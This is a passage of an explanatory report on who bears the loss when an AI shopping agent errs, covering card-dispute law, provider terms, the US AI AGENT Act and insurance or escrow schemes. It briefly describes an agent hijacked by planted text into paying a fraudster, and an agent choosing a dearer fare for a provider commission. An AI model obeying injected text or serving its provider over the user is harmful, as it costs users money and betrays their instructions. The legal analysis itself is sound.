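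The UK adds two protections that matter more for Failure A. When someone uses a credit card to buy an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act generally makes the card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract. Maya could claim the $580 from the card company when no ticket arrived. However, section 75 requires a particular link between the customer, the card company and the seller. That link might be missing if a provider took her money and paid the seller itself.

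Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse consumers whom criminals trick into sending money from one UK account to another, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. The scheme does not cover card payments. It is hard to apply to an agent's transfer because it was written for cases where a person is deceived, whereas here the planted text deceived the software and Maya never saw it.

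In November 2025 the EU reached a political agreement to replace much of PSD2 with a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation, which will require refunds for customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. The regulation doesn't apply yet, so in December 2026 a European bank handling an agent's payment must still follow PSD2, adopted in 2015.

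## What the agent's provider owes the user

In Failure B, the airline delivered the ticket it sold, and Maya's bank probably doesn't have to refund her. Wagman describes purchases like this as "authorized, delivered, and wrong". Maya may therefore try to recover her $540 from the provider, which chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and designed the approval screen.

### What providers' terms say

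OpenAI updated its *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November, the day it began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet. The terms make users of dots responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must set clear instructions and limits, review what the agent does, and monitor their accounts. If a transaction goes wrong, they must promptly report the error to their bank or payment provider.

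The word "content" covers the discount in Failure C. For Failure B, the terms refer Maya back to her bank. According to Wagman, the separate terms for ChatGPT Wallet preserve her card dispute rights and leave merchants responsible for delivery and returns. Neither provision helps much with a ticket that the airline issued correctly.

Companies that supply payment tools to developers use similar language. Coinbase's *AgentKit* lets developers build agents that make payments and trade digital assets. In its developer-platform terms, Coinbase (2024) makes the platform's user "solely responsible" for deciding whether a transaction is appropriate, even when that user is building a service for other people. If those terms cover AgentKit, a developer who used it to build Maya's agent would struggle to get Coinbase to cover the $540. Maya's contract would be with the developer.

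Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, goes further. Its *Agent Platform Terms of Use* hold users responsible for transactions that an agent starts through Circle's command-line tool "with your credentials or under your instructions". A hijacked agent uses Maya's credentials without following her instructions, so this wording would cover Failure A as well as Failure B. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" makes it easier for her to argue that a payment to a criminal was not made for her.

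### Breach of contract

A term that makes Maya responsible for her agent's purchases may mean only that she has to pay the airline. It doesn't clearly excuse the provider for doing its own work badly. US courts tend to interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it, so Maya could accept that the purchase was hers and still claim that the provider broke its contract with her.

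To hold the provider liable for a trip that the agent booked against her conditions, a user would need to identify a promise that the provider broke. An advertisement might have promised that the agent follows the user's booking conditions. Many states also require a company that sells a service to perform it with reasonable care. The provider could reply that it sold her access to software and never agreed to arrange her travel.

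Providers also commonly supply software "as is", meaning without the promises about quality that the law would otherwise imply. US courts generally enforce clear disclaimers between a company and its customer, but may refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable or that shields the company from liability for its own fraud or gross negligence. A general disclaimer also doesn't easily cancel a specific promise.

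A cap on damages could limit what even a successful claim recovers. OpenAI's December 2024 general terms for US consumers limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. With these terms, a free user could recover at most $100 of the $540, while the cap for a customer who had paid $200 a month for a year would be $2,400. The terms also excluded indirect losses and sent most disputes to arbitration, although customers could still use small-claims courts. Few people will hire a lawyer over one ticket, so appeal courts may rarely interpret such terms.

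Consumers in the EU have more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The Digital Content Directive requires a digital service to match its contract and to perform as a consumer can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the consumer can ask the company to fix it, and may then be entitled to a price reduction or to end the contract. National law determines whether they can also claim the cost of a ticket if the agent buys the wrong one.

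In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't exclude that duty by contract. A provider could still argue that it supplies only digital content, for which the Act has different rules. Maya might lose these protections if she subscribed to the agent mainly for her consulting business.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

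To win in negligence, Maya would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her loss. One wrong ticket is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful company's agent can also make mistakes. She would have a better case if the provider knew that its agent confused dates and still left the full date off the approval screen. Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant must still prove each element of the claim.

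The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle. Under it, US courts generally don't allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss when the dispute is about what one party to a contract should have done for the other. The usual reason is that the parties could have decided in their contract who would bear the loss. This reason is weaker when one party wrote all the terms and the other only clicked "accept", but the rule still applies to many consumer contracts.

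Some states make an exception for careless false statements. In those states, if the agent had wrongly told Maya that it had bought a refundable ticket, and she had missed a chance to cancel as a result, she could claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss from Air Canada on that ground, but the case was Canadian and the defendant was the company whose policy the chatbot misdescribed.

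Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that the manufacturer was careless. US courts have begun to apply it to AI software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of a chatbot app. But product liability generally covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, not money lost because the product did its job badly.

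### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

Several of its rules would suit a dispute over an AI agent. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can't exclude its liability by contract.

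The directive covers only some kinds of damage, however:

| What the defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Orders the wrong medicine, which injures the user | Yes |
| Deletes the user's family photographs | Yes, for the cost of the lost data |
| Deletes files that the user needs for work | No, because it excludes data used for professional purposes |
| Pays a fraudulent seller $580 (Failure A) | No |
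| Buys a $540 ticket for the wrong week (Failure B) | No |

The last two losses are purely financial. The directive's preamble lists "pure economic loss" among the types of damage that should not by themselves trigger liability under it. If the agent's mistake had injured Maya, she could claim earnings lost because of the injury, but she can't claim the price of a bad purchase on its own.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have made a user's claim against an agent's provider easier to prove where national law requires proof of fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The directive would not have created a new right to compensation for financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that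 it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Maya's position in Europe therefore depends on national law. French courts can award compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. German law usually doesn't allow this outside a contract, so her agreement with the provider would matter more there.

### The AI AGENT Act

A US bill would impose duties on some agents, and providers couldn't use their terms to remove those duties. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July.

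The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a legal category, the custodial user agent, for software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Platforms that have had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year count as large, and they would have to give these agents access on the same terms as the agents' users.

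In return, a custodial user agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising or profiling;
- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete;
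- pass authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and only if that agent has the same duties.

#### Care and loyalty

Failure B would breach the second duty because Maya asked for a refundable ticket. It might also breach the duty of care if a prudent person would have checked the week. She wouldn't need to show that the agent was serving somebody else.

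The duty of loyalty, which means acting in the user's interests, applies when two fares meet all of Maya's conditions and the agent picks the more expensive one because that airline pays the provider a commission. Maya gets what she asked for and may never learn that she overpaid. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that business models change and that users can't see such conflicts. Wagman wants enforceable standards on whose interests an agent serves and how it discloses paid influence.

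The bill would let a provider earn commissions from affiliate links as long as it didn't put its own interests above the user's, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office. An issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) recommends that both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent have a duty to act free from undisclosed conflicts of interest.

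Under the June draft, neither a contract nor the user's consent could waive the duties, and terms that conflict with them couldn't lower what a user may reasonably expect. So a provider's statement that Maya must check everything herself wouldn't excuse an agent that ignored her request for a refundable fare.

#### The register and technical standards

A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, before its agents could use the platforms' interfaces. It could register by declaring that it met the requirements. The FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days, and the FTC could later remove a provider whose agents broke the rules. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise.

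The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open technical standards, or to publish models if none existed. These standards or models would cover limited and revocable credentials, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and records that others can audit.

The definition of a provider includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves. Read literally, the draft would require Maya to register with the FTC before connecting her own open-source agent to a large shop's interface.

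#### What the bill leaves open

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that S. 5051 doesn't address when an agent legally binds its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses. Its example is a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected.

Under the June draft, Maya could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no express right to sue. The FTC could seek penalties, and existing law lets it ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks FTC rules, but it is unlikely to do so over one ticket. The draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider only if they form "a pattern or practice", but it requires the provider to take reasonable steps to make its agents comply.

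The draft would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' actions that result from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of harm to users.

Some agents may also fall outside the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. If Maya's agent worked that way, the provider could argue that it wasn't a custodial user agent and had none of these duties. The provider could make the same argument if Airline X had too few customers to count as a large platform.

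Warner is the bill's only sponsor, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that another bill, from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. That bill would not help a user whose agent bought the wrong ticket.

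### Objections to the bill

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. A useful audit would need reliable records of why an agent acted, but models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't reliable enough. When several agents work together, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused a bad result.

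The June draft is less demanding than this objection suggests, because it requires records of actions and doesn't mention reasons. The records would have to include Maya's request to show that she asked for a refundable fare, and the draft doesn't specify whether they must. Goodman also accepts that a legal requirement can come before the technology needed to meet it, if government has the capacity to push the development of auditing methods.

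Her second concern is that an agent often has to guess what its user wants. People care about price, quality, status and ethics, and these can conflict. An honest mistake may look much like a choice that favours the provider. This is a serious problem for the duty of loyalty in cases like the commission on two similar fares. It matters less in Failure B, where the agent departed from an explicit instruction and the reason is irrelevant.

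Goodman also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to decide which agents may operate. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Private certification would reduce the FTC's workload, but the concern would remain because the FTC would choose the certification bodies.

Davis Wright Tremaine raises two objections from business. Limits on advertising and profiling could push providers towards subscriptions, and requiring platforms to admit agents could give attackers more ways in. On the first point, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave like a fiduciary, someone legally required to put another's interests first. On the second, the June draft would let a platform set reasonable security standards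 and refuse agents that fail them. The agent's provider would have a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC.

### Ways to allocate the loss

Since neither current law nor the bill clearly makes the provider pay, several proposals would settle the question in advance. Their results for Failure B depend on whether the terms that Maya approved were correct:

| Rule | She approved a refundable fare for 12 January, and the agent bought something else | She approved 19 January, non-refundable, without noticing |
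|---|---|---|
| Current US law and typical provider terms | Maya, unless her contract claim succeeds or the airline knew her terms | Maya |
| Whoever can prevent the mistake most cheaply | The provider | Probably the provider; Maya might share the loss if the prompt was clear |
| A shift like the one for chip cards | The company that failed to send or check her terms | Maya |
| Insurance bought by the provider | The insurer, apart from any excess | The insurer, if the policy covers misreadings; otherwise Maya |
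| Agentic Risk Standard | The underwriter, which may recover from the provider | Maya, unless the agreement covers misreadings |

#### The cheapest preventer

Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an approach that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose agents book the wrong week once in 1,000 trips, and each mistake costs $540. The average loss per booking is then 54 cents:

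540 × 1/1,000 = $0.54

The provider could compare each booking with the user's original request and calendar. If this cost 2 cents per booking and caught half of the mistakes, it would prevent an average of 27 cents of loss per booking. Maya could also check the date herself, which would take ten seconds, or about 17 cents of her time at $60 an hour. If she caught half of the mistakes she saw, her check would prevent 27 cents of loss without the provider's check but only 13.5 cents after it, so it would be worth making only if the provider didn't check.

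On these figures, the provider should make the check and bear the loss if it doesn't. Real error rates are unknown, and a different rate could change this conclusion. Full compensation could make users careless about their instructions, so a rule might reduce the refund for someone who ignored a clear prompt.

The airline can't tell that Maya wanted a different week, but it can make mistakes cheaper to correct. US rules have long required airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours on tickets that customers buy directly at least a week before departure. If Airline X offers cancellation and Maya notices the wrong date that evening, she can cancel the ticket and nobody loses the $540.

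#### The chip-card precedent

In October 2015 the main US card networks changed who paid for certain counterfeit card fraud. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only its magnetic stripe, the loss moved from the bank to the shop's side of the transaction. This gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals and left customers' existing protection unchanged.

A similar rule for agents could make whichever company hadn't adopted signed payment mandates cover the loss. Maya's provider would pay if it didn't send her refund condition, and the airline would pay if it didn't check a condition the provider had sent.

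The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a chip only verifies that the card is genuine, while a mandate can pass every check and still contain the wrong week. Second, the 2015 change applied to companies already bound by the networks' contracts. Agent providers have no formal role in card disputes, so the networks would have to create one, perhaps as a condition of registration.

Private companies may be slow to agree on such a rule. Wagman thinks industry standards are well suited to identity and payment credentials but weak on liability, because every company would rather someone else bear the loss.

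#### Insurance

A provider could insure its users against agents' mistakes, much as American Express has promised to do for some cardholders. On the invented figures above, an insurer would have to charge 54 cents per booking to cover claims, plus its costs and profit. If the agent made ten times as many mistakes, claims would cost $5.40 per booking. Insurers therefore need data on errors per purchase, which providers don't generally publish.

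Insurance lets a party pay a predictable premium instead of facing an uncertain loss, but it doesn't by itself determine who should be liable. Wagman argues that clear liability rules would make the risk easier to price. If the provider buys the policy and premiums rise after claims, it has a reason to improve its agent. It has less reason to do so if Maya buys the policy herself.

#### The Agentic Risk Standard

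The Agentic Risk Standard, proposed in 2026, combines insurance with escrow, in which a third party holds money until a task is done. It treats the agent's fee and the user's purchase money differently.

Suppose Maya pays $10 for the booking service. The $10 stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done what the parties agreed. The $540 airfare can't be held in escrow, because the airline requires payment before it issues the ticket. An underwriter therefore assesses the risk of the purchase and charges a premium. The underwriter may require the provider to put up collateral, and it promises to compensate Maya for specified failures.

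After Failure B, Maya would submit the agreed terms and the ticket. If the terms specify a refundable fare for 12 January, the underwriter pays her $540 and can recover some or all of it from the provider's collateral. She also gets her $10 fee back. If the agent instead wrote 19 January and "non-refundable" into the terms and she accepted them, the evaluator treats the job as finished and releases the fee. Unless the agreement covers misreadings, the underwriter rejects her claim, and she loses $550 plus any premium she paid.
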